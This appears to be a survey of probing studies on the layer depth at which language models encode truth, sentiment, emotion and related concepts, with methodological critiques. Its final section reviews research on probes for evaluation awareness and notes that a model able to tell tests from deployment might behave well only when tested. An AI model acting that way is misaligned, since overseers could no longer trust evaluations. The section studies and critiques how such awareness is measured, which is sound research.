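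The instruction also made the representation of truth more similar across tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0, F1 and F2 without the instruction and 1.0 with it. A probe trained on two-operation equations reached 0.96 with the instruction. The deeper layers therefore seem to contain a truth direction that is partly shared between arithmetic and geography, but it doesn't extend to counting. A probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on F4, although a probe trained on F4 itself reached 0.82.

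Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma found something similar in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) when they supplied a background passage. They told models to support or refute a statement, then measured the direction between the activations just before a true reply and those just before a false one, with and without the passage. In early layers, the two directions were nearly at right angles. They came closest around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, but never coincided completely. When the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, they often moved apart again in later layers.

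Convergence is easier to see within a single task. For F0 to F3, Poulis and colleagues compared probe directions between layers and found that they differed from one another in early layers but were much more alike in late layers, with a sharp change in the middle of the network. The convergence was weaker for counting and arithmetic.

### Reported peaks side by side

Two recent layer sweeps appear to disagree about which layer is best. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) wrote 300 questions on finance, medicine and transport, such as whether a retired client should choose high-yield or treasury bonds. Marín followed each question with a right or wrong one-token answer and used a probe to classify the answer from the activations at that token. In six models, the probe's accuracy peaked at relative depths from 0.21 to 0.52.

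Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets and reports that linear decoding of hallucination peaks between 40% and 90% of the depth. Three of the datasets are standard benchmarks of questions or claims in natural language, and the fourth contains simple generated facts.

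The table lists these results with the others, using each study's own layer numbers. The first two rows give layers chosen by something other than a probe's score.

| Study | What the label describes | Token read | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark, LLaMA-2-13B | Truth of a statement | Full stop | 0.38, from patching |
| Bao and colleagues, Llama and Mistral models, 7B to 70B | Truth of a statement, including negated and compound ones | Last token | 0.33–0.41, from the ratio of variance between classes to variance within them |
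| Vicidomini, 14 models of up to about 3B | Truth of a statement, some about obscure facts | Full stop | 0.36–0.63 |
| Marín, six models, 1B to 13B | Correctness of a supplied answer | The answer | 0.21–0.52 |
| Aiersilan, three models, 7B to 8B | Correctness of a supplied answer or claim | Last token of the answer | 0.41–0.71 for linear probes on the three benchmarks |

The evidence for the extreme depths is weaker than it looks. In Marín's study, only StableLM-2 1.6B peaked at a depth of 0.21, and the other five models peaked between 0.35 and 0.52. Peak accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.09 across the five test folds, and accuracy fell by only 0.07 to 0.12 between the peak and the last layer, so the data can locate the peak only roughly. The models also differ in family, not just size, so they are a poor test of whether size changes the depth of the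 peak. A sweep of seven sizes of Qwen2.5 is a better test.

The upper end of Aiersilan's band comes from a nonlinear probe on Qwen2.5-7B, which reached its highest AUROC, 0.998, at layer 25 of 28. The best linear probe on the same data scored 0.997 at layer 19. The reported peak therefore moves from 68% to 89% of the depth because of a 0.001 difference in AUROC on about 80 test examples. With linear probes, the benchmark peaks were at 41% to 56% of the depth in the Llama and Mistral models and at 68% to 71% in Qwen.

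On the generated facts, the Llama model's best layer was the last one, because scores were at or near 1.00 over several late layers. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower AUROC by at most 0.02.

Truth may not become readable later across the whole Qwen family, because Vicidomini's Qwen2.5 models, which had between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, peaked between 0.47 and 0.57 of the way through their layers. The two studies used different datasets, model sizes and kinds of probe, and any of these could explain why the other study's Qwen peaks came later.

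### Labels, tokens and difficulty

A probe for truth can predict either whether a statement in the input is true or whether the model's own answer is correct. This distinction does not explain the disagreement between Marín and Aiersilan, because both studies supplied the answers. Neither measured the depth at which a model's own errors, the usual meaning of "hallucination," are most readable.

Bao and colleagues tested a probe on a model's own answers, but at only one layer. They trained the probe on simple statements and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. About 55% of all the answers were correct, compared with 64% of those the probe classed as true. The truth of simple statements and the correctness of a model's own answers therefore overlap, but not enough to assume that both are easiest to read at the same layer. Adarsh and colleagues come closer to testing a model's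 own answers across layers. They read activations just before the model replied, and their probes were often most accurate in the middle layers. But their models wrote falsehoods because the prompt told them to, not by mistake.

The choice of token has clearer effects. Vicidomini compared sentences with and without a final full stop. With it, the probe reads the full stop, and AUROC at the embedding, before the first layer, is exactly 0.5. Without it, the probe reads the word that makes the sentence true or false, and AUROC at the embedding averaged 0.534 across six models. Marks and Tegmark likewise found that activations at the last word sometimes grouped by country, whether or not the statement was true. Marín and Aiersilan both read the end of the answer, where a probe can also pick up the word itself, although Marín's probes started at chance.

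A probe that reads the wrong token can miss the concept completely. On Marín's seventh model, Qwen2 1.5B, the probe scored 0.50 at every layer. The tokenizer had split some answers into several pieces, so the probe was reading activations at the wrong position. Taken at face value, these scores would mean the model doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at any depth.

The effect of difficulty is the best established of the three, because Poulis and colleagues changed the task while keeping the model, token and type of probe the same. The depth at which truth is most readable seems to depend on the number of steps needed to check a statement, which a low probe score does not reliably indicate. Aiersilan's linear probes scored lowest on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of plausible misconceptions, in all three models, yet the best layer for TruthfulQA in the Llama model was layer 13 of 32,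 the earliest of the four datasets.

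## At what depth can sentiment be read, and do more complex concepts need more layers?

In most of the models tested, probes distinguish positive from negative movie reviews best near the middle layers. The peak is slight, though, and in one model the scores at layers 3 and 14 differ by a single test review. The popular claim that more complex concepts peak deeper has only limited support. Answers that take several steps to work out become readable at later layers than properties evident from the words themselves, but probe scores for both often peak at about the same depth.

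### A direction for sentiment

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) studied sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with either two positive words or two negative ones, and recorded the residual stream at the adjective.

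They then looked for a sentiment direction at each layer in five ways:

- the difference of means between positive and negative adjectives
- the weights of a logistic regression probe
- the line between the centres of two clusters, found without using the labels
- the direction in which the activations varied most, also without labels
- a direction trained so that swapping activations along it changes the model's next word as much as possible

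In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. Their similarity to a random direction was below 0.03.

The sentiment of a single word is therefore readable almost immediately, but sentiment in context takes more layers. In "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" reads as negative at first and as positive a few layers later. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 such negated phrases in GPT-2 small. Between layers 1 and 10, the sentiment score flipped in all 27 phrases along the direction found by logistic regression, and in 78% to 96% of them along the other directions. Truth also becomes readable later when a statement contains "not".

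They also tested whether directions learned from the template work on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of one-sentence movie reviews. They paired positive phrases with negative ones, swapped activations along the sentiment direction at one layer, and measured how far the model's answer moved. The swap tended to work best near the middle of the model. At its best layer in Pythia-1.4B, the trained direction reversed the answer in 53.5% of pairs, compared with 12% to 17% for the other four directions. As with dates, the layer where the swap most affects the output is not necessarily the layer where the concept is most readable.

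### Sentiment collects at punctuation

Language models can store sentiment at punctuation as well as at the words that express it. In one experiment, Pythia-2.8B read short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, then had to predict how one of them would feel about a gala. Replacing the activations for a whole phrase such as "John hates parties," with those for "John loves parties," reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 75%. Replacing only those for the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and replacing only those for the commas reduced it by 37%. As with truth at the full stop, attention must have copied the sentiment to the comma.

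Models rely on these summaries more when the text is longer. After the researchers inserted 22 irrelevant tokens, the full stops mattered 15% more than the phrases before them. Models also use these summaries in real reviews. On SST reviews with commas that the model had classified correctly, removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas cut accuracy to 82%, nearly half the drop.

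The depth at which sentiment becomes readable depends on the token. A probe on "hates" can succeed in the first layer, but a probe on the last token can succeed only after attention has moved the sentiment there. A single direction may also be too simple a description of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the representation may vary with how a text uses sentiment, and Tigges and colleagues suspected that their direction would split into more specific ones.

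### Layer sweeps for sentiment

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested twelve kinds of classifier on the layers of three sizes of Llama. Three of their four datasets contain movie reviews labelled positive or negative. The fourth has six labels: joy, sadness, anger, fear, love and surprise. The table gives the best layer for a classifier on the last token, with its relative depth in brackets. The best classifier was linear for nine of the twelve pairs of model and dataset.

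| Dataset | Llama 3.2 1B, 16 layers | Llama 3.2 3B, 28 layers | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (SST with two labels) | 8 (0.50) | 13 (0.46) | 14 (0.44) |
| IMDB reviews | 8 (0.50) | 13 (0.46) | 11 (0.34) |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 8 (0.50) | 13 (0.46) | 14 (0.44) |
| Six emotions | 7 (0.44) | 4 (0.14) | 4 (0.13) |

When only the last token's activations are used, the best layer for the reviews is at or a little before half depth in all three models. When Di Palma and colleagues instead joined the mean, maximum and minimum of the activations over all tokens, accuracy on SST-2 in the 8B model was 96.05% at layer 3 and 95.99% at layer 14. The best layer moved by a third of the network, but the difference in accuracy amounts to one of the 1,821 test reviews.

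A less direct test gives slightly later peaks. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) built an axis from unpleasant to pleasant out of passages about nine emotions, then tested how well it sorted SST-2 reviews at six depths. Standard models did best at 0.50 to 0.67 of their depth, and AUROC varied by no more than 0.02 across that band. Models trained to imitate the output of a reasoning model did best at 0.86 or later, and their AUROC was more than 0.20 lower at mid-depth. However, the axis came from other text, so a low score at a layer could mean that the axis didn't transfer to reviews. A probe trained on reviews might still read their sentiment at that layer.

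The accuracy of sentiment probes also levels off in diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly refining a whole passage instead of writing from left to right. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probed four of these models. In Dream, which has 28 layers and 7 billion parameters, accuracy was already 88.5% at layer 0, and it rose to 95.0% at layer 8 and 97.6% at layer 13. Most of the information a sentiment probe uses is evidently in the words themselves, so the deeper layers can add little.

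### Emotions do not settle at one depth

In the Llama sweep, accuracy at telling six emotions apart peaked at an earlier layer than accuracy at telling positive from negative, and much earlier in the two larger models. This is the opposite of what we would expect if finer distinctions needed more layers. The reason is probably that individual words are enough to identify the emotion. With activations pooled over all tokens, the best layer for emotion in the 8B model was layer 0, where accuracy was 87%. The best accuracy on the last token was only 69%.

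Di Palma and colleagues found the peak in Llama 3.2 3B at layer 4 of 28, but *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) found it at layer 14, using different data. Zhang and Zhong used about 400,000 Reddit-style posts labelled with six emotions or "neutral". A language model assigned the labels and wrote or rewrote some of the posts. They tested five depths with a small nonlinear probe on the last token. In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy was 74% at a quarter of the depth, 78% at half and 77% at the end. In Qwen3-4B, it rose from 72% at half depth to 80% at three quarters, then fell to 79%.

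In *Emotion2Skill* (2026), accuracy at reading an even finer set of 27 emotions peaked at about two thirds of the depth in two sizes of Qwen3. The peak was 37% at layer 24 of 36 in the 8B model and 39% at layer 26 of 40 in the 14B model. The 14B results cover only seven layers, from 18 to 30, so they could not have shown an early peak. The 8B results were also uneven from layer to layer, with accuracy dropping from 24% at layer 18 to 22% at layer 20 before reaching its maximum.

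Two further studies show why the layer where a probe reads emotion best doesn't mean much without a comparison. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a linear probe distinguished ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy at its selected layer, layer 11, and did about as well anywhere from layer 8 to layer 17. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 54.6%, far above the chance level of 10%, so using the activations improved accuracy by only 9 percentage points. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), the eight-emotion task was too easy to show which layer was best. AUROC reached 1.000 in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, yet the reported peaks were at layer 18 and layer 32 of 32.

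### The "concept depth" hypothesis

The claim that complex concepts need deeper layers has its fullest statement in *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The study trained logistic regression probes at every layer of nine models: two sizes of Gemma (2B and 7B), two of LLaMA-2 (7B and 13B) and five of Qwen, from 0.5B to 14B. Each of its nine datasets has a yes-or-no label:

- **Facts:** Cities (whether a city is in a country), CommonClaim (whether a statement is common knowledge) and Counterfact (whether a fact, often an obscure one, is true)
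- **Emotion:** STSA and IMDb (positive or negative reviews), Sarcasm (sarcastic headlines) and HateEval (hate speech in tweets)
- **Reasoning:** StrategyQA (questions such as whether a llama could give birth twice during a particular war) and Coinflip (whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone)

Jin and colleagues defined two measures of depth. Let αᵢ be the probe's accuracy at layer i of a model with d layers, numbered from 0, and let βᵢ = αᵢ / αᵢ₋₁ be the ratio of accuracies at neighbouring layers. Then

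jumping point = min { i/d : βᵢ ≥ 1.1 }

converging point = max { i/d : |βᵢ − 1| < 0.03 }

The jumping point is the first layer where accuracy rises by at least 10% relative to the previous layer. It is a poor measure for comparing an 18-layer model with a 40-layer one, because it depends on how many layers the rise is spread over. If accuracy climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 in four equal steps, the first step is a 20% increase and counts as a jump. If the same climb takes ten equal steps, no step is an increase of more than 8%, so there is no jumping point.

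The converging point has a more serious problem. It should mark where accuracy stops changing, but the formula takes the *largest* depth at which the change is small. Once accuracy levels off, every later layer qualifies, so the formula returns the last one. Consider a ten-layer model with accuracies of 0.50, 0.51, 0.70 and 0.90 at layers 0 to 3, and 0.91 at layers 4 to 9. Accuracy settles at layer 4, but the converging point is layer 9. Using the minimum would give layer 1, before the climb starts. The definition should use the first layer after which *all* changes stay small.

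Jin and colleagues report early converging points for tasks whose accuracy hardly changes, but their printed formula gives late ones, so they may have used a different rule. Either way, the accuracies are better evidence than the converging points, including for their finding that larger models converge earlier.

### Which datasets are complex?

To test whether complexity predicts depth, researchers must decide which concepts are complex before they look at the probe results. Jin and colleagues measured difficulty separately, by prompting three chat models to answer the questions. But they also define an easy dataset as one that probes classify accurately at early or middle layers, and their final grouping follows the probe curves. The table compares that grouping with the chat models' average accuracy and gives probe accuracy at four depths in Gemma-7B.

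| Dataset | Chat models | Final group | 25% depth | 50% | 67% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinflip | 0.59 | Complex | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| CommonClaim | 0.65 | Easy | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Sarcasm | 0.66 | Easy | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| StrategyQA | 0.70 | Complex | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Counterfact | 0.71 | Complex | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| HateEval | 0.76 | Easy | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
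| STSA | 0.91 | Easy | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Cities | 0.92 | Easy | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| IMDb | 0.94 | Easy | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

CommonClaim and Sarcasm are classed as "easy" and StrategyQA and Counterfact as "complex", even though the first two were harder for the chat models. The argument that complex concepts need more layers is therefore partly circular, since late readability helps to define which concepts count as complex.

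CommonClaim is probably in the easy group because accuracy was a poor choice of score. Jin and colleagues say that models understand it in shallow layers, since accuracy is high from the start. But at the first layer of Gemma-7B, where accuracy was 0.74, the F1 score was only 0.05. F1 is low when a probe misses most positive examples, and this probe was giving nearly every statement the more common label. AUROC, which doesn't reward this, rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.75 at half depth.

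The division into facts, emotion and reasoning doesn't predict the order either. Probe accuracy rose later on Counterfact, a set of facts, than on any of the four emotion datasets. Counterfact's statements have much the same form as those in Cities, and Jin and colleagues illustrate both datasets with the statement that Tokyo is in Japan. The more obvious difference is that Counterfact also includes statements about places like Kanata South Ward. Obscure facts are harder to know than famous ones, but they don't make the concept of truth more complex.

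The results are still consistent with a narrower hypothesis, that concepts requiring several steps to work out become readable later. After the first quarter of the layers, probes in Gemma-7B gained another 12 to 28 points on the three complex datasets and at most 5 on the others. They improved most on Coinflip, which requires several steps because the model has to work out whether the number of flips is odd or even. Coinflip has only 500 examples, 100 of them for testing, so its scores could be off by several points. Likewise, the truth of arithmetic statements becomes readable later than the truth of simple factual ones.

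Scores on the complex datasets climb later but do not always peak later. In LLaMA-2-13B, all three complex datasets scored highest at half depth among the six depths that Jin and colleagues report, and so did STSA, HateEval and CommonClaim. In both models, scores on the complex datasets start low, rise late and fall by 5 to 31 points by the last layer, whereas scores on most of the easy ones plateau early and stay near that level.

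### Do different models put concepts in the same order?

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, compared many more concepts using measurements from psychology, which fixes the labels independently of any probe. Their 58 features of English words include how often a word occurs, how concrete it is and how pleasant people find it. They tested ten models, five of them text generators with 14 to 32 billion parameters. In place of the peak layer, they mainly used the centre of mass of each curve:

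centre of mass = Σ (ℓ/L)·Δℓ / Σ Δℓ

Here Δℓ is how much better the probe scores at layer ℓ than at its worst layer, after subtracting the score of a probe trained on shuffled labels. The formula uses the scores from all layers, so one unusually good layer can't change the result much.

Word frequency was most readable in early layers, and concreteness and pleasantness in later ones. This order was more consistent across models when the researchers averaged each word's activations over 50 real sentences than when they presented the word on its own. Rank correlations between the five text generators ranged from 0.58 to 0.94 with averaging and from −0.12 to 0.68 for words on their own. Even with averaging, the lowest correlation among all ten models was 0.23, between Mistral-24B and DeBERTa, a model related to BERT. Scores also stayed at 80% to 90% of their best across large parts of the network,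 so a consistent order need not mean large differences in depth.

Grammatical properties don't consistently become readable in later layers as they get more complex. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) tested 25 models and six languages. Linear probes identified a word's dictionary form best in layers 0 to 2 and got worse with depth. In Turkish, their accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25. Nonlinear probes lost less accuracy, so some of the information remained in a form that linear probes couldn't read. Inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, is arguably more abstract than a word's identity, but it was readable with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer, so it has no meaningful peak.

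Even word identity may not become steadily harder to read with depth. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the exact input token was hardest to read in roughly the middle half of the network. Readability partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the end. Because readability is high in two separate regions, word identity has no single depth that can be used to rank it against other concepts.

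The ranking of task types is also unreliable. Bouwens's *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* probed four models with 215 prompts from 16 categories. Some categories, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable earlier than others in all four models. This is consistent with the results for StrategyQA and Coinflip, because recognizing a prompt as a logic puzzle doesn't require solving it. The rest of the order depended on how Bouwens scaled the activations before probing. The ranking from the standard method correlated at only 0.29 with the ranking from unscaled activations, and at 0.10 with the ranking after scaling every activation vector to the same length.

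### Near the input or near the output

Results for one small model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) suggest a different explanation for some of these orderings. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B and probed the last token of each prompt, before the model began to answer. The range in the table covers the layers where probe accuracy was within one standard deviation of the peak.

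| What the probe predicts | Peak layer, of 28 | Range | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the question is about events after the model's training data ends | 13 | 10–20 | 0.98 |
| Whether the answer will be correct | 18 | 10–28 | 0.82 |
| The same, for questions about earlier events | 18 | 9–28 | 0.85 |
| The same, for obscure questions about earlier events | 7 | 1–28 | 0.81 |
| Whether the model will refuse, rather than answer wrongly | 28 | 16–28 | 0.89 |

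The peak at layer 7 is uninformative, as Kazei points out, because almost any layer would do as well. The clearest contrast is between the first row and the last. Whether a question is about recent events is a property of the input, and a classifier using only features of the question's text got it right 95% of the time, often by using a year mentioned in the question. Refusal is a property of the output, since the model is about to write an opening such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the last layer prepares the next token.

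The two concepts differ in whether the label describes text the model has read or text it is about to write, and neither is obviously more complex than the other. Correctness, which depends on both the question and the answer, peaks at a depth between the other two, but its range is too wide to support much of a conclusion. The correctness probe also beat the best predictor based on question features by only 2.4 percentage points.

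### Can complexity predict a depth?

Across models, properties that individual words reveal tend to become readable early, before properties that depend on combining words. The finer rankings change with the model, the token and the scaling, so a ranking from one model doesn't reliably predict the exact layers in another.

Studies have defined "complexity" in too many ways to allow a better answer than this. If it means the number of labels, 27 emotions should peak later than positive and negative sentiment. Yet in Qwen3-8B, *Emotion2Skill* puts the peak for the 27 emotions at layer 24, while *Nine Emotion Centroids* puts the peak for sentiment at layer 31. The two papers use different methods, so this doesn't prove the reverse order. If complexity means lower accuracy by chat models, sarcasm should peak later than obscure facts, but it peaks earlier.

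A more promising definition of complexity is the number of steps a model must complete before a label is available, because researchers can set that number in advance. Coinflip would make a good test, since they could vary how many people in the story flip the coin while keeping the total number of people, and the length and wording of the prompts, the same. However, a transformer can process several people in parallel, so the number of layers it needs may not match the number of steps in a human solution.

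## Does the peak move as models get larger?

The best evidence suggests that the peak's relative depth hardly changes as models get larger. In seven versions of one model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a probe for truth always did best between 64% and 80% of the way through the layers. A study of 16 other models also found peaks at similar relative depths regardless of size. One study instead found that the peak jumps from the last layers to the first as models grow, but its earliest peak comes before the model has begun to process the text.

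The peak can stay where it is while other parts of the curve change. In larger models, concepts might become readable earlier, and accuracy might drop less between the peak and the last layer. These two claims rest on different evidence, and both depend a lot on how we measure them.

### Seven sizes of Qwen2.5

Wu and Wei's test is the cleanest because it varies the size of the model and keeps almost everything else the same. Their truth dataset consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of statements that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is paired with the false statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps". The facts come from Wikidata5M, a large public database, and cover 37 relations, such as where someone was born or who directed a film. The wrong answer in each pair is the right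 answer for another subject, so a probe can't succeed by learning that some answers are usually false.

Wu and Wei also kept each relation entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so a probe trained on military service and birthplaces might be tested on statements about marriages. They sampled people and things from every level of fame, so many of the facts are obscure.

Spelling still gives some clues about which statements are true. For example, one of the test relations is given names, and a true statement might be that the given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi. A classifier given only the text of one statement reached an AUROC of 0.85 on this relation and 0.61 on one other. The clues were the same for all seven models, so they are unlikely to explain a difference between sizes.

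Wu and Wei put each statement in a chat template and probed the last token, which is part of the template and so is the same for every statement. Information about the statement can reach that token only through attention. At the first layer, the probe performed close to chance, with an error (1 minus AUROC) of 0.40 to 0.48.

They used 100,000 labelled statements to train a probe on every layer. The relative depths and the number of layers left after the peak are calculated from the layer numbers they published.

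| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Layers after it | Reduction in probe error from using the best layer, not the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 8 | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 10 | 0.085 |
| 3B | 36 | 27 | 0.75 | 9 | 0.056 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 9 | 0.049 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 0.65 | 17 | 0.022 |
| 32B | 64 | 45 | 0.70 | 19 | 0.025 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 16 | 0.018 |

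The best layer for reading whether a statement is true rose from about 16 to 64 as the models got larger. It would have stayed near 16 if models needed a fixed number of layers to compute this. A fixed distance from the output doesn't fit well either, because using the average distance of between 12 and 13 layers gives a prediction that is off by 3 to 6 layers at every size. A fixed 70% of the model's depth comes within three layers of the best layer for the six smaller models, but for the 72B model it predicts layer 56, which is eight layers too low.

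The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers. The 7B model has five times as many parameters because its layers are wider, but its peak is only one layer later. In this one comparison, width alone seems to make little difference to where the peak falls.

### Is there a drift towards later layers?

The 72B model has the deepest peak in the table, which might suggest that the peak moves slowly towards the output. A straight line fitted to the seven relative depths gives

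relative depth ≈ 0.66 + 0.04 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

so each tenfold increase in parameters moves the peak later by about 0.04 of the depth. In an 80-layer model, that is about three layers. (This is a calculation from the published layers. Wu and Wei don't fit a trend to them.)

The trend is weak. The slope's standard error is about 0.03, so seven points like these could easily come from a family whose peak doesn't move with size. The trend also depends largely on the 72B model, without which the slope falls to about 0.01. Neighbouring sizes differ by more than the trend predicts, and the peak moves from 0.75 in the 3B model to 0.68 in the 7B model, opposite to the trend.

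A drift of this size would probably not matter much in practice. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested three models, from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, on three concepts. From three eighths of the depth upward, the AUROC for a given model and concept varied by no more than 0.04 between layers. A layer chosen in advance, at about 0.44 of the depth, always had an AUROC within 0.006 of the best layer's. Because AUROC varies so little across these layers, the best layer could move by a quarter of the network with almost no effect on it.

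The choice of text and token seems to matter more than size. Vicidomini found truth peaks between 0.47 and 0.57 in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 3B when the probe read the full stop. Wu and Wei's probe read the end of a chat template, and their peaks for the same sizes are between 0.64 and 0.75. The datasets also differ, but the token is a likely reason for the gap, since information about the statement has to travel further to reach the end of the template. The gap averages about 0.17, while the fitted trend shifts by only about 0.09 from 0.5B to 72B.

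This test covers only one model family and one concept. Wu and Wei also trained probes on other families and on five other tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, but they tested every layer only for truth in Qwen2.5.

### Sixteen models and a different concept

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) broaden the evidence somewhat in *Knowing Before Answering*. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Their probe predicts whether the documents contain one answer to the question, no answer, or two contradictory answers.

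Each of the 2,391 questions had three versions, one for each label, and each version came with five documents. Invented names replaced the original ones in the documents so that the models could not answer from memory. A classifier based on word frequencies was right 36% of the time, only slightly better than the 33% expected from guessing. The probes on the models' activations were right 69% to 91% of the time.

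Huq and colleagues tested every layer of 16 models, from 90 million to 32 billion parameters, at the last token of the prompt. Linear readability usually rose and then fell with depth, peaking in the middle or upper-middle layers. The peak's relative depth was broadly similar across model sizes. This agrees with Wu and Wei's finding, on a task that requires comparing several documents instead of checking one fact.

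The two exceptions were the smallest and largest models. The smallest, Falcon-H1-Tiny-90M, peaked earlier than any other, but it is also a hybrid that uses attention only in part, so its size may not be the cause. For the largest, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, Huq and colleagues say that the information is readable in early layers "as well", which could mean a long plateau rather than an early peak. They suspect that the model's unusual training history is the cause. They do not list Qwen3.5-27B, which is nearly as large, as an exception.

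The study can rule out a large effect of size more reliably than it can measure a small one. "Broadly similar" is a judgement from plotted curves, where a drift of 0.04 per tenfold increase in model size would be hard to see. Four of the 16 models are the same 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 at different stages of training, so there are fewer than 16 independent comparisons.

### A peak that jumps to the first layer

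Manek reports a much bigger effect for evaluation awareness, or whether a text comes from a test of an AI model or from its real use ("deployment"). This matters because a model that can tell the difference might behave well only when tested. Manek probed 11 models, including six of the seven Qwen2.5 sizes that Wu and Wei used. The peak layers in this table are calculated from Manek's relative depths.

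| Qwen2.5 model | Peak layer | Relative depth | AUROC at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8 of 24 | 0.330 | 0.711 |
| 1.5B | 27 of 28 | 0.960 | 0.791 |
| 3B | 35 of 36 | 0.970 | 0.792 |
| 7B | 16 of 28 | 0.560 | 0.690 |
| 14B | 1 of 48 | 0.021 | 0.754 |
| 32B | 2 of 64 | 0.031 | 0.730 |

Gemma 2 shows a similar pattern. Its peak is at 0.885 in the 2B model and 0.976 in the 9B model, but at 0.304 in the 27B model. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B both peak in the middle layers.

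Manek tentatively suggests that small models rely on local or surface cues, which take many layers to become linearly readable, while larger models represent the overall context of the prompt in a more abstract form that a probe can read in early layers. Manek also notes that a probe can't show whether the model uses the information.

A serious problem with this reading is that the 14B model's peak, at layer 1 in Manek's numbering, is in the bare embeddings, before any attention has run. Each token's vector there contains no information about the surrounding tokens, so the probe can't be detecting an abstract representation of the overall context. The 32B model's peak comes after a single layer, so its vectors can contain some context, but not much.

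### What the probe can measure at layer 1

The method makes the layer 1 result even harder to interpret. Manek built the probe from one dataset and tested it on another. The first contains 203 pairs of prompts, each with a short answer, such as A or B, added at the end. The probe's direction is the mean activation at the answer token for evaluation prompts minus the mean for deployment prompts.

Suppose that the answers are just A and B. At layer 1, the activation at the answer token is then simply the embedding of one of these letters, e_A or e_B. If a share p of the evaluation prompts end in A, and a share q of the deployment prompts do, the difference of the two means is

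w = [p·e_A + (1 − p)·e_B] − [q·e_A + (1 − q)·e_B] = (p − q)(e_A − e_B)

Manek then scales w to length 1, so the size of p − q no longer matters. The direction is just the difference between the embeddings of two letters, and it contains nothing about tests or deployment. (If p and q are equal, w is zero and there is no direction to use.)

The second dataset has 400 texts, half of them about evaluation and half about deployment. To score a text, Manek projects the activation at every token onto w and takes the average. At layer 1, this comes to

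score = Σ f_v · (w·e_v)

where f_v is the share of the text's tokens that are the word or fragment v. The score depends only on how often each token occurs. Shuffling the text would not change it. An AUROC of 0.754 therefore shows that the two groups of texts use different words, and that these differences happen to line up with w.

Wu and Wei tested a classifier that only counts words and short phrases on 14 publicly available safety datasets, and its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. Unlike Manek, they trained the classifier on examples from the same dataset, but their result shows that the words alone often reveal the label. Manek checked whether the models had memorized the test texts and found no sign of it. However, a text can be new to a model and still contain many words like "benchmark".

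Besides the first layer, two features of the method could move the peak. The probe's direction comes from one answer token, but its score is an average over the whole prompt, and there is no reason for these to match equally well at every layer. The sign is also uncertain, because the direction points from deployment to evaluation but Manek treats deployment as the positive class when computing AUROC. Unless AUROCs below 0.5 were flipped, a layer where the probe worked as intended would get a low AUROC and would not be chosen as the peak.

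The scores are also modest. With 200 texts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.025. The best layer of the 27B Gemma model has an AUROC of only 0.586, so its position is very weak evidence. Manek reports the peaks but not the full curves, so layer 1 of the 14B model might score clearly higher than the middle layers or barely higher.

Manek also asked the models directly whether each text came from a test or from deployment. Their answers give the early peaks some support in Qwen2.5, where the three largest models were right 59% to 62% of the time and the late-peaking 1.5B and 3B models did no better than guessing. The pattern was reversed in Gemma 2, where the late-peaking 2B model was right 77% of the time and the 27B model 51%.

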